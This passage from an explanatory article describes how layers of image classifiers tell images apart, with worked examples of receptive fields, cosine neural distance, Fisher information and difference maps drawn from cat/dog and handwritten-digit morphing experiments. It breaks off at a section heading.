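# Why the early layers of image classifiers track local image differences, and how to explain layer-by-layer change by image features

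## What it means for a layer to tell two images apart

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class, one label from a fixed set such as cat and dog. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the picture in a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the numbers before it. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from a Stanford course on computer vision, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) put the heyday of these networks at roughly 2012 to 2020 and note that a different design, the transformer, has taken over since 2021. Convolutional networks are still useful for studying how a picture becomes a label, because each number in their early layers is computed from a known patch of the image.

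An image classifier should give the same label to two photographs of the same dog, one with its mouth shut and one with its tongue out. Yet the photographs may produce very different numbers in one layer of the network and almost identical numbers in another. Following a single picture through a small network helps show how this can happen.

### From pixels to a label

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, trained a network to classify 180×180-pixel photographs of cats and dogs. The network has three blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a max pooling layer, and a global average pooling layer follows the last block. The paper doesn't give the filter size, so the calculations below assume 3×3 filters and 2×2 pooling, both common choices.

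A colour photograph enters as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, or 97,200 numbers in all. A convolutional layer works on them with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The layer places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and writes down the result. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum with the same weights, until the filter has covered the whole image. (Strictly speaking this is a cross-correlation, the name under which D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a textbook chapter, introduces it.)

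Suppose the picture is grayscale and each of the filter's three rows holds the weights −1, 0 and 1. Over a patch that is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, each row contributes 1, so the total is 3. If only the left column is bright, the total is −3. Over an evenly bright patch, the total is 0. The filter therefore responds to one kind of vertical edge, wherever it lies in the picture.

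The results form a grid called the filter's activation map. A 3×3 filter fits into a 7×7 image in only 5×5 positions, so its map is smaller than the image unless the designer pads the image with a border of zeros. Each convolutional layer in the cat and dog network has 64 filters and so produces 64 maps. A filter in the second layer spans all 64 maps of the first, so it can combine, for instance, an edge in one map with a colour contrast in another. The weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors in the final labels. Li and colleagues report that filters in the first layer often come to match edges at various angles or pairs of opposing colours, while deeper filters tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

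An activation function follows each convolution. Here it is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The edge with the bright side on the left, which scored −3, now scores 0, the same as a blank wall.

Max pooling then shrinks each map by dividing it into small squares and keeping only the largest value in each. If a square holds 3, 0, 1 and 0, the output is 3, and it stays 3 if that value moves to another corner of the square. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the benefit as some level of translation invariance, meaning that a small shift in the picture may not change the output.

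Global average pooling goes much further, because it replaces each entire map with its average. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed it as a substitute for the large, densely connected layers that used to end such networks. In that design, the last convolutional layer has one map per class, and each map's average serves directly as the evidence for its class. The cat and dog network has 64 maps and two classes, so it feeds the 64 averages into a final decision step. In both designs, averaging discards position, so a strong response in the lower left corner counts as much as one in the centre.

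The decision step turns the averages into class probabilities. The standard function is softmax, which converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, for example 0.97 for dog and 0.03 for cat.

### Layer codes and receptive fields

The layer code, or neural code, of an image is the list of all activation values that one layer produces for it. Every image has one code per layer, and the codes differ greatly in length. In the cat and dog network, the first convolutional layer's code contains more than two million numbers if padding keeps the maps at full size, while the global average pooling layer's code contains 64.

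Layers also differ in how much of the image can affect each unit's value. A unit is one position in one map, and its receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) stress that a change anywhere outside the receptive field does not change the unit's value at all.

The size of the field follows from the architecture alone. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a general formula, which for a simple chain of layers amounts to this rule:

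new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × spacing

The spacing is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units of the layer below. It starts at 1 and doubles after each pooling step with a stride of two.

A pixel has width 1. One 3×3 convolution increases the width to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and a second increases it to 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Pooling over 2×2 squares adds 1 × 1, which makes it 6. Pooling also doubles the spacing to 2, so the next 3×3 convolution adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels instead of 2. Applying the same rule through all three blocks gives these values.

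| Stage | Receptive field of one unit | Numbers in the layer code |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1×1 | 97,200 |
| 1st convolution | 3×3 | 2,073,600 |
| 2nd convolution | 5×5 | 2,073,600 |
| 1st max pooling | 6×6 | 518,400 |
| 4th convolution | 14×14 | 518,400 |
| 2nd max pooling | 16×16 | 129,600 |
| 6th convolution | 32×32 | 129,600 |
| 3rd max pooling | 36×36 | 30,976 |
| Global average pooling | whole image | 64 |

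The widths up to the sixth convolution match those that *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists for VGG, a deeper network whose units reach a width of 212 pixels by the last pooling layer.

A unit at the end of the first block covers 36 of the image's 32,400 pixels, which is enough for a piece of an edge or a patch of pink but far too little for a face.

Even these figures overstate the influence of the outer pixels. A pixel in the middle of a receptive field can reach the unit by many routes, and a pixel at the edge by very few. Along one line of the image, two 3×3 layers give the five pixels of the field 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. In two dimensions, the central pixel has nine routes and each corner pixel has one. Luo and colleagues proved that in many cases, as layers are added, the influence spreads out in a bell curve around the centre. The region with substantial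 influence, which they call the effective receptive field, then widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to that number. They derived this for simplified networks and confirmed it on artificial ones with random weights. In some deep networks, the effective field starts small and grows during training.

### Three questions about a difference

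The statement that a layer tells two images apart can answer any of three questions:

- Do the codes of these two images differ?
- Do the codes of the two classes differ?
- Does the network use the difference?

In an invented layer with two units, one unit responds to pink near the mouth and the other to pointed ears. A dog with its mouth shut gets the code (0, 1), and the same dog with its tongue out gets (5, 1). A cat with its mouth shut gets (0, 4), and a yawning cat with a visible tongue gets (5, 4).

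The two dog pictures are 5 apart in this layer, while the dog and the cat with closed mouths are only 3 apart. For these individual pairs, the layer discriminates better between two pictures of one dog than between a dog and a cat. Discrimination here means telling two images apart, regardless of their labels.

The classes also differ in the ear unit, which is 1 for every dog and 4 for every cat, but not in the pink unit, which takes the values 0 and 5 in both classes. A single pair of images can't show whether the classes differ, however far apart the two codes are, because a class difference is a difference between groups of images. It also depends on which pictures are in the collection. If tongues appeared only in the dog pictures, the pink unit would also separate the classes, at least partly.

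The later layers determine whether the network uses the difference. If the next layer gives the pink unit a weight of zero, the tongue has no effect from that point on, even though the code clearly showed it. If the weight is large, the tongue could push the label towards dog or cat.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) devised a tool that bears on the first two questions. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the code of one layer, without changing the network, to predict the classes or any other property. A probe for tongues would succeed on the invented layer even if every later weight on the pink unit were zero, so its success wouldn't show whether later layers use that information.

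A failed probe can also mislead, because the difference between classes may be present in an early layer in a form that takes more computation to extract than a simple probe can do. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the contents of an image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information than the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them. Processing never adds information about the image, so the last layers of a classifier cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels did, but they can hold it in a form that a simple decision step can use.

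### Categorical perception

Psychologists drew a similar distinction between naming things and telling them apart. In an identification task, a listener names the class of a sound. In a discrimination task, the listener judges whether two sounds differ. The classic example, and the starting point for Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, is a 1957 experiment by Liberman and colleagues with the syllables /ba/ and /da/. They synthesised a continuum, a series of sounds that led from one syllable to the other in even steps, by varying how the second formant, a resonance of the voice, moves. American listeners were better at telling a /ba/ from a /da/ than at telling two versions of /ba/ apart, even when the physical difference was the same.

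Categorical perception is better discrimination across a class boundary than within a class, for steps of similar physical size. Experimenters have reported it for colours running from blue to green, for musical intervals, and for faces that morph from Kennedy into Clinton. The steps must be similar in size because if the step across the boundary were the largest physical change in the series, even a device with no information about classes would respond to it most. The corresponding check for images is to measure the input-space difference, which is how much two pictures differ in their pixels, whatever their classes.

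Researchers no longer accept the original, strong version of categorical perception, which held that listeners discriminate sounds only by their labels and so cannot distinguish two sounds with the same label. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, reviews 50 years of experiments, concludes that they offer little strong evidence for any form of the effect in speech, and attributes the classic result to the demands of the tasks. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* is less critical, calling the pattern reliable for consonants, more so than for vowels, while saying that listeners can also hear differences within a class. *Consistency in phonetic categorization predicts successful speech-in-noise perception* adds that some people hear the continuum as more gradual than others do.

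Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use the weaker definition, which allows discrimination within a class. It suits networks well enough, because a researcher can compute the distance between two layer codes directly, without relying on a listener's memory or guesses. But the dispute about speech makes the human case poor evidence for what a network ought to do, so researchers have to measure the codes to find out.

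### A tongue in the early layers

When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal ran image continua between cats and dogs through their trained network, the first convolutional layers responded most to a tongue sticking out of a mouth, and the last layers did not respond to it. Training rewarded the network only for correct labels, so it is puzzling that its first layers responded more to a tongue than to the change from cat to dog. The lack of response in the last layers is also puzzling, because dogs pant and a visible tongue could well have been a clue to the class.

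The first step is to measure how far apart two neighbouring images lie in each layer. The next is to trace that distance to a feature by finding which part of the picture produced it. That finding should then be compared with the effect expected from depth alone, given small receptive fields at the bottom of the network and averages over the whole image at the top. Testing for class comes after that and requires many cats and dogs, some with visible tongues and some without, because one dog cannot show whether a tongue counts as evidence for "dog" or merely as a change in appearance. Interpretation comes last, since what we can conclude about the network from a layer's code depends on the results of the earlier steps.

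## Measuring what each layer tells apart along a sequence of images

A researcher can find out what a layer tells apart by showing the network a series of images that changes gradually from one picture into another, and measuring how much the layer's code changes at each step. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal borrowed this design from experiments on people and animals, including one in which monkeys looked at pictures that morphed from dogs to cats. For a network, the procedure is:

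1. Choose two end images, either from different classes or, as a control, from the same class.
2. Build a continuum of images that leads from one to the other.
3. Run every image through the trained network and record its code in each layer.
4. In each layer, compute the distance between the codes of neighbouring images.
5. Plot these distances along the continuum, with one curve per layer.
6. Add the class probabilities, the pixel distance between neighbours, and the layer distances of an untrained twin.

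The class probabilities locate the boundary, where both classes are equally probable. The pixel distance shows which steps make large changes to the pixels. The untrained twin has the same architecture but random weights, so its curves show how much of the pattern arises without training.

The following numbers are invented to show how to read such a plot. The continuum has six images, from a dog to a cat, and the dog's tongue disappears between the second and third images.

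| Step | Probability of dog | Pixel distance | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.99 to 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.98 to 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.97 to 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.85 to 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.12 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The early layer's distance rises and falls with the pixel distance, whether or not a step crosses the boundary. The late layer's distance peaks between images 4 and 5, where the label changes but the pixels change no more than in most other steps. If the late layer of the untrained twin didn't have the same peak, training would be the likely cause.

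### Building the continuum

Mixing the pixels of a dog picture and a cat picture in changing proportions gives a sequence from one to the other, but each image in between merely superimposes the two, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out. A quarter of the way along, each pixel would take three quarters of its value from the dog and one quarter from the cat. The halfway image would have two muzzles and up to four ears, unlike the ordinary photographs the network was trained on. A tongue in the dog picture would fade evenly over the whole sequence, so there would be no step at which it disappeared.

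Mixing has the advantage that every step changes the pixels by the same amount. Methods that produce more plausible pictures lack this advantage, so the pixel distance has to be measured and plotted separately.

For handwritten digits, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. To morph a 4 into a 9, they encoded both digits, moved in a straight line from one list to the other, and decoded points along the way. The intermediate images look like plausible handwritten digits because the decoder was trained only to rebuild digits.

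For cats and dogs, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns random numbers into pictures, and its discriminator scores how well those pictures match real ones. Training improves the two in turn. The code and pretrained generator came from the software accompanying *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (Miyato and Koyama, 2018). This generator also takes a class label, which acts through conditional batch normalization, which rescales and shifts the generator's internal values differently for each class. If the random numbers stay fixed while the scale and shift change gradually from one class's values to another's, one object turns into another. Miyato and Koyama show a series that changes from a geyser to a Tibetan terrier, then a mushroom, then a robin.

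The generator was trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the cat and dog classifier was trained on a different database. The morphs were therefore new to the classifier, but an error in the generator could appear in all of them.

Changing the generator's settings in equal steps doesn't always change the picture by equal amounts. Fur may change colour slowly over ten images while a tongue appears almost entirely between two of them. Without the pixel distance, a researcher could mistake such a jump for something the classifier had learned.

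### The distance between two codes

Neural distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two images' codes in the same layer:

D(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖)

Here f(x) is the layer code of image x. The dot product in the numerator multiplies each unit's value for one image by its value for the other and adds the products. The length ‖f(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. Since ReLU leaves no negative values, the distance in the cat and dog network ranges from 0, when the codes point in the same direction, to 1, when no unit responds to both images.

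The invented layer in the previous section had one unit for pink and one for pointed ears. The dog's code was (0, 1) with its mouth shut and (5, 1) with its tongue out. The dot product of these codes is 1 and their lengths are 1 and about 5.1, so the neural distance is 1 − 1/5.1, or about 0.80.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal chose this measure because it makes layers of different sizes easier to compare. The codes in their cat and dog network range from 64 numbers to about two million, and straight-line distance tends to grow with the number of units. Duplicating every unit in a layer would multiply its straight-line distances by √2 without allowing the layer to distinguish anything more. The cosine distance would stay the same, as it would if every activation doubled.

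However, neural distance ignores the overall strength of the responses. The cat with its mouth shut had the code (0, 4), and the dog had (0, 1). The straight-line distance between these codes is 3, but their neural distance is 0 because they point in the same direction. The measure therefore misses the only difference between the classes in that layer. A real layer has many more units, and two images will seldom differ in strength alone. But a change of contrast can come close in an early layer, because it multiplies all the responses by the same factor when the biases are near zero. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest trying measures that take the absolute strength of the responses into account.

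A different problem is that a large response common to all images can shrink the neural distance between them. If both units in the invented layer responded with an extra 10 to every image, the straight-line distance between the two dog pictures would still be 5, but their neural distance would fall from 0.80 to 0.02. A low curve may therefore reflect a large shared response rather than a failure to tell the images apart. The position of a peak within one layer's curve is safer evidence than the curve's height relative to another layer's.

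Normalizing a measure can lose information that distinguishes layers. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) uses a related measure, which describes each layer by its sensitivity to small changes of the image in many directions, to match corresponding layers of independently trained networks. With 768 random directions, this method matched 85.1% of the layers correctly. Keeping only the relative sensitivity to each direction and dropping the total reduced the figure to 55.7%. The result doesn't carry over directly to the length of a code, which is not the same as total sensitivity.

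The cosine distance also isn't a true metric, because the distance between two codes can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For codes at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the first and last are 1 apart, but the two steps between them measure 0.29 each, or 0.59 together. Adding up the steps of a continuum therefore doesn't give the distance between its ends. For a small angle θ in radians, the distance is about θ²/2, so doubling the angle of a step makes its peak about four times as high.

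### Neural Fisher information

The cosine distance is a stand-in for a quantity with a firmer basis in theory. Neural Fisher information measures how sensitive a layer's noisy code is to a small change in the stimulus. Let x be the position along the continuum and r the layer's response, which varies at random from one presentation of an image to the next. P(r|x) is the probability of response r at position x. Neural Fisher information is then

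F(x) = −∫ [∂² ln P(r|x) / ∂x²] P(r|x) dr

The second derivative measures how sharply the log probability of a response curves as x changes. Where it curves sharply, the response fits only a narrow range of positions on the continuum, so it helps locate the image. The integral averages over all possible responses, and the minus sign makes the result positive.

If each unit has independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ, F is the sum, over all units, of the squared slope of the unit's average response, divided by σ². For a single unit whose average response rises from 2.0 to 2.3 as x increases by 0.1, the slope is 3. With σ = 0.5, F is 9/0.25 = 36.

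Psychologists measure how well somebody can tell two stimuli apart by a quantity called d′ (d-prime), the gap between the average responses to the two stimuli divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For two neighbouring images a small distance δx apart, and an observer who makes the best possible use of the responses, the link is

d′ = |δx| √F(x)

In the example, d′ is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is also the rise of 0.3 divided by the noise of 0.5. Given one response, an ideal observer choosing between two equally likely images would correctly identify the one that caused it about 62% of the time. Adding a second unit with the same slope and equal, independent noise would double F to 72 and raise d′ to about 0.85, and the observer would be right about 66% of the time. Fisher information also limits how precisely x can be estimated from the responses, since the variance of an unbiased estimate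 cannot be smaller than 1/F.

An ordinary trained classifier has no noise when it runs, so the same image always produces the same code, and computing F requires assuming some noise. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the outputs of deterministic image networks. They compute the sensitivity to any small distortion ε of an image s as √(εᵀI(s)ε), where I(s) is a matrix version of Fisher information that covers all directions of change. They caution that these values are guaranteed only in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of the image, and that Gaussian noise does not describe neurons in the brain well. A step between two morphs is small but not infinitesimal, so the values are only approximate there, and the approximation is less reliable when a tongue appears within one step.

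The choice of x matters as much as the choice of noise. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani note that x can stand for pixel values, positions within the space of natural images, or a series of stimuli that an experimenter controls, and that changing x changes the scientific question. F measures a layer's sensitivity to a particular series of changes, such as those along a continuum from a dog to a cat, so a layer with low values on that continuum could still respond strongly to a change in the background.

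There is a mathematical reason to expect the cosine distance to behave like F. For a small step, it equals half the squared straight-line distance between the two codes after each is scaled to length 1. If every unit of these scaled codes had the same independent Gaussian noise, that quantity would be proportional to their Fisher information multiplied by (δx)². Under that assumption, neural distance would correspond to the square of d′, so a peak four times as high as its surroundings would mean discriminability had doubled.

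### Checking the stand-in

That argument depends on a convenient kind of noise, so it needed a test. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first compared the two quantities directly in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023), then repeated and extended the comparison in *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025).

They used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. It had two hidden layers (the layers between the image and the output) of 256 units each. In the last hidden layer, they gave each unit noise that grew with the square root of its response, roughly as it does in biological neurons. Because the noise was independent across units, they could calculate the layer's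 exact Fisher information by adding up the values for each unit.

Neural Fisher information, averaged over ten training runs, was highest near the boundary between the digits on a continuum of 31 images from a 4 to a 9. After Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal fitted the scale and offset of the cosine distance, its curve nearly matched the Fisher information curve. They found the same agreement on a continuum from a 1 to a 7 and in a network with four hidden layers. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the cosine distance includes no noise and ignores the overall strength of the neural activity.

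Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had found similar evidence in the 2021 paper, using an artificial problem. They trained a network with one hidden layer to sort numbers into two overlapping classes. For each number, they simulated 10,000 noisy responses and searched for the input that would have produced each response without noise. These reconstructed inputs should lie close together where the code is sensitive, and they did near the class boundary, where the neural distance was also greatest.

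The digit check covers the last hidden layer of fully connected networks with independent noise. If noise entered earlier, the units of later layers would share some of it, and the exact Fisher information would no longer be a simple sum. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal say this makes Fisher information hard to compute and any substitute hard to test. They didn't repeat the check on convolutional layers or photographs. The cosine distance is therefore better supported for the late layers of a classifier than for the early convolutional layers in which the tongue appeared.

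### Cats, dogs and a tongue

For the cat and dog experiment, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used the Kaggle Dogs vs. Cats database of 25,000 photographs. They trained the three-block network described in the previous section ten times from different random starting weights, with 100 passes through the training photographs each time. Because the database was fairly small, they flipped photographs horizontally at random and rotated them by up to 36 degrees in either direction. During training they added random noise to the activations after the first two blocks and after the global average pooling layer. This technique, called Gaussian dropout, makes a network less likely to memorize its examples. The trained networks classified about 95% of the test photographs correctly.

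The test images formed two circular continua, one showing the animals' faces close up and the other showing their whole bodies. Both used the same two types of dog and two types of cat. Each continuum began with a dog, changed into a cat, then into a cat of another type, then into a dog of another type, and finally back into the first dog. Each of these four stretches had eight images and shared an end image with the next, so a full circle had 4 × 8 − 4 = 28 images.

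The circular design provides a control. The class changes on two of the four stretches, and on the other two one cat becomes another cat or one dog becomes another dog. A layer's distance should rise on all four stretches if the layer responds to any change from one animal to another, but only on the two where the class changes if it responds to class.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the last convolutional layer of each of the three blocks and the global average pooling layer. The networks classified the morphed cats and dogs correctly. The global average pooling layer, the last hidden layer before the decision, showed categorical perception as defined earlier. It had strong peaks at the boundaries between cats and dogs, and elsewhere its codes hardly changed, even while one type of dog was turning into another.

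Distances in the first convolutional layers had no clear peak at the boundaries. They mostly followed the pixel distance, and both were greatest where a tongue sticks out of a mouth. The tongue didn't affect the distances in the last hidden layer. Ranking the steps of the continuum by distance therefore gives very different orders in the early layers and the last one. In the early layers, a change in one part of the mouth can produce a larger distance than the change from dog to cat.

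The last convolutional layers fell in between. They had a clear peak at the boundary between cats and dogs but still told apart neighbouring images within a class. Some differences within a class therefore survive almost to the end of the network, even after the class begins to dominate.

The early layers' peak at the tongue coincides with the largest change in the pixels themselves, so a general sensitivity to edges and colours would be enough to produce it. Without the pixel distance, one might take the peak as evidence that training had produced units specialized in tongues. The plots also include the same networks before training, but Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use the comparison with the pixels, not the untrained curves, to explain what the early layers respond to.

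The earliest layer in the plot is the network's second convolutional layer. With the filter sizes assumed in the previous section, each of its units covers a 5×5-pixel patch, far smaller than a mouth. Neural distance summarizes the whole layer, so the plot can't show whether a few units changed a lot or thousands changed slightly.

### Why the digits gave a different result

In the digit experiments, neural distance peaked at the class boundary in every hidden layer, including the first. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal began with a single continuum of 16 images from a 4 to a 9, two digits that classifiers often confuse. Before training, the neural distance along the continuum was fairly flat in both hidden layers of their perceptron. After training, it peaked clearly at the boundary. Only the weights differed between the two measurements, so training produced the peak.

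They then repeated the measurement on a large scale, with a perceptron of three hidden layers. They took the first 100 test images of each digit and paired the first 4 with the first 9, the second 4 with the second 9, and so on for all 45 combinations of two digits. This gave 4,500 pairs, and they joined each pair by a continuum of 50 images. A path from one digit to another may pass through a third, so they kept a continuum only if the probabilities of its two end classes added up to more than 0.95 at every point. They also dropped continua with the boundary too close to one end, which left 1,650.

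Before averaging the curves, they shifted each one so that its class boundary lay at the centre. The average curves for all three hidden layers peaked there, and the peak was more pronounced in each successive layer. This matches their theoretical expectation that a code trained for classification should be most sensitive where a small change in the image affects the class most.

Averaging may partly explain the contrast with the cats and dogs. If one digit continuum contained a sudden change within a class, such as a loop closing in a single step, the first layer might show a peak as striking as the tongue's. But other continua would have their sudden changes in other places, so averaging 1,650 aligned curves would smooth out those peaks and keep only what happens regularly at the boundary. Averaging can't explain everything, because the single continuum from 4 to 9 also had a peak at the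 boundary in its first hidden layer.

The networks also differ in architecture. Every unit in the first layer of a perceptron receives the whole image, so training can adjust it to the overall shape of a 4 or a 9, whereas a unit in an early convolutional layer receives only a small patch. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also trained a convolutional network on the digits, and its first layer was no more class-specific than that of an untrained network, as measured by their categoricality index (a score that compares distances between classes with distances within them). The early layers' behaviour is therefore unlikely to be specific to photographs of cats and dogs. However, the main digit study and the cat and dog experiment differ in task, images and networks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture.

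### Limits of the cat and dog measurements

The cat and dog result rests on two continua, which aren't independent because they contain the same types of animal and come from the same generator. Ten training runs make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one set of starting weights. The error bars in the plot are 95% confidence intervals that reflect how much the curves vary from run to run, but not how much they would vary with other animals, poses or backgrounds. A narrow error bar at the tongue means that all ten networks responded similarly to the same few images. The digit study instead averages over many pairs of images, so it supports a general statement about the digits that passed the selection.

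More continua would also help to separate the effect of the tongue appearing from the effect of where it appears. The tongue may appear close to the class boundary in one continuum and far from it in another. With many continua, a researcher could record where the tongue appears in each and average the curves twice, once aligned on the boundary and once aligned on the tongue. An early layer that follows the input should peak more clearly in the average aligned on the tongue.

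The tongue's role in the peak is less certain than the distances themselves. Neural distance is a single number for each pair of neighbouring images, so it doesn't show which pixels are responsible. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal attribute the peak to the tongue because it is the conspicuous change at that point. But a generator that adds a tongue may also open the mouth, darken the area around it and alter the fur on the chin, and any of these changes could contribute to the distance. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal report no edited image with only the tongue removed.

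## Tracing a layer's distance to a part of the image

To show that two codes differ because of the tongue, a researcher has to find the units that produced the distance and the pixels that drove those units. The researcher then tests this explanation by changing those pixels and measuring the distance again.

### Dividing the distance among the units

Neural distance splits into one share per unit. Divide each code by its own length, so that both have length 1, and call the results û and v̂. Then

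D(u, v) = ½ Σᵢ (ûᵢ − v̂ᵢ)²

This holds for steps of any size, because multiplying out the squares gives ½(1 + 1 − 2 û · v̂), and û · v̂ is the cosine similarity. Unit i's share is half its squared difference.

Each unit in a convolutional layer has a position and a channel, which corresponds to the filter that produced it. Summing the shares of all channels at each position gives a difference map, which shows how much of the distance comes from each position. Summing each channel's shares over all positions gives its filter's contribution, so the filters can be ranked. For the second convolutional layer of the cat and dog network, which uses padding, the difference map has 180×180 cells and fits exactly over the photograph.

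Deeper layers have coarser maps and larger receptive fields, but position in the map still carries information. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues, 2022) inspected the activation maps of networks trained on ImageNet and found that strong activations at every layer lined up with features in the corresponding region of the image, even where the units could in theory draw on a large part of the image.

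Adding up the shares inside an outline of the tongue gives the tongue's contribution to the distance. If the outline covers 1% of the picture but contains 60% of the distance, most of the peak comes from that area. The same sum for the lips, the chin and the dark inside of the mouth shows how much the generator's other changes contributed. Units near an outline take in pixels from both sides of it, and deeper units cover larger areas, so these sums are less exact in deeper layers.

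### How scaling can misplace a difference

Suppose a layer has four units. One image has the code u = (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has v = (1, 1, 1, 3), so the codes differ only in the fourth unit. Their lengths are 2 and about 3.46.

| Unit | u | v | û | v̂ | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.022 |
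| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.067 |

The distance is 0.134, but only half of it goes to the fourth unit. The other half goes to three units that gave the same response to both images, because the larger fourth value makes v longer, and dividing by that length lowers the other three values. A difference map would therefore highlight parts of the image that did not change.

The simplest safeguard is to make a second map from the unscaled codes. In this example, the squared differences are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the second map shows change only at the one place where the unscaled codes differ. If a place is bright on the scaled map but dark on the unscaled one, the scaling caused the brightness.

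The two maps are closely related:

D(u, v) = [‖u − v‖² − (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)²] / (2‖u‖‖v‖)

In the example, this is (4 − 2.14) / 13.86, or 0.134 again. When the two codes have nearly the same length, the second term almost vanishes and the maps agree. Scaling therefore distorts the map little when a change is confined to a small part of a large layer. If 100 units out of 10,000 rise from 1 to 3 and the rest stay at 1, the changed units receive 96% of the distance. A tongue should stay in its place on the map of an early layer with two million units, but scaling could badly blur the map for the 64-number code at the end of the network.

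Unscaled values can't be compared from layer to layer. *Learning Similarity Metrics for Numerical Simulations* (2020) reports that leaving out normalization significantly harmed a learned similarity measure. One alternative tested there divides every feature vector by the greatest length found in the training data, which preserves differences in length. For a single pair of images, dividing all the squared differences by 2‖u‖‖v‖ has a similar effect, keeping the pattern of the unscaled map while putting it on the scale of the cosine distance.

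*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) instead scales the code at each position separately in LPIPS, a measure of how alike two pictures look to people. LPIPS scales the vector of channel values at each position to length 1, then averages the squared differences over the image. A tongue then cannot affect the scaling at the ear, but faint responses count as much as strong ones. If two channels over a blank wall change from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), the cosine distance there is 1, the highest possible value.

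No choice of scale helps when part of the picture moves. Sjögren and colleagues made five pairs of images in which a detailed region had shifted across a plain background. In all five, position-by-position comparison wrongly placed at least one plain-coloured or random-noise picture closer to the original than the shifted version was. When they discarded position by sorting each channel's values by size before comparing them, the shifted version was closer than the plain and noise pictures in every pair.

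A morph can easily move a dog's head by a few pixels, which would make the difference map bright along the outline of the whole head. If most of the distance disappears after sorting the values, movement is a more likely cause than a new feature.

### Similarity maps

Much of the work on tracing comparisons back to the image explains why two pictures are similar rather than why they differ. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) studies networks that place pictures of the same face, landmark or hotel room close together. Some of them end in global average pooling, as the cat and dog network does.

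An average is a sum over positions, so the cosine similarity of two averaged codes is exactly a sum of one term per position. Each term is the dot product of the channel values at that position with the other image's averaged code, divided by a constant. Drawing the terms over the image gives a similarity map. If the network takes the maximum of each channel instead of the average, the channel's entire contribution comes from the position with the maximum.

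For two rooms in different hotels, the map highlighted similar light fixtures on the headboards. Stylianou and colleagues also found that the top ten channels in a face network accounted for less than 30% of the similarity on average, across 1,000 pairs of pictures from the same class. Listing only the strongest filters at the tongue could likewise leave out most of the distance.

Reversing the colours of a difference map doesn't give a similarity map, because the same unit can contribute a lot to both. In the four-unit example, the products ûᵢv̂ᵢ are 0.144 for each of the first three units and 0.433 for the fourth. The fourth unit, the only one that changed, therefore supplies half of the similarity as well as half of the distance. Similarly, a mouth that is strongly pink in one picture and faintly pink in the other could be bright on both maps.

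The same algebra yields a difference map for an averaged layer. At each position, every channel contributes the difference between the two images' scaled values, multiplied by the difference between the channel's two averages. Adding up these contributions at each position and dividing by twice the number of positions gives terms that sum to the distance. Some terms can be negative because a change at one position partly cancels a change elsewhere. If a pink patch moves from left to right and the averages stay the same, the whole map is zero.

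In the cat and dog network, the grid before averaging has only 22×22 positions, so stretching it over the photograph produces a smooth heatmap that looks more precise than it is. A map closer to pixel resolution requires a method that works back through the layers.

### Pairs of pixels

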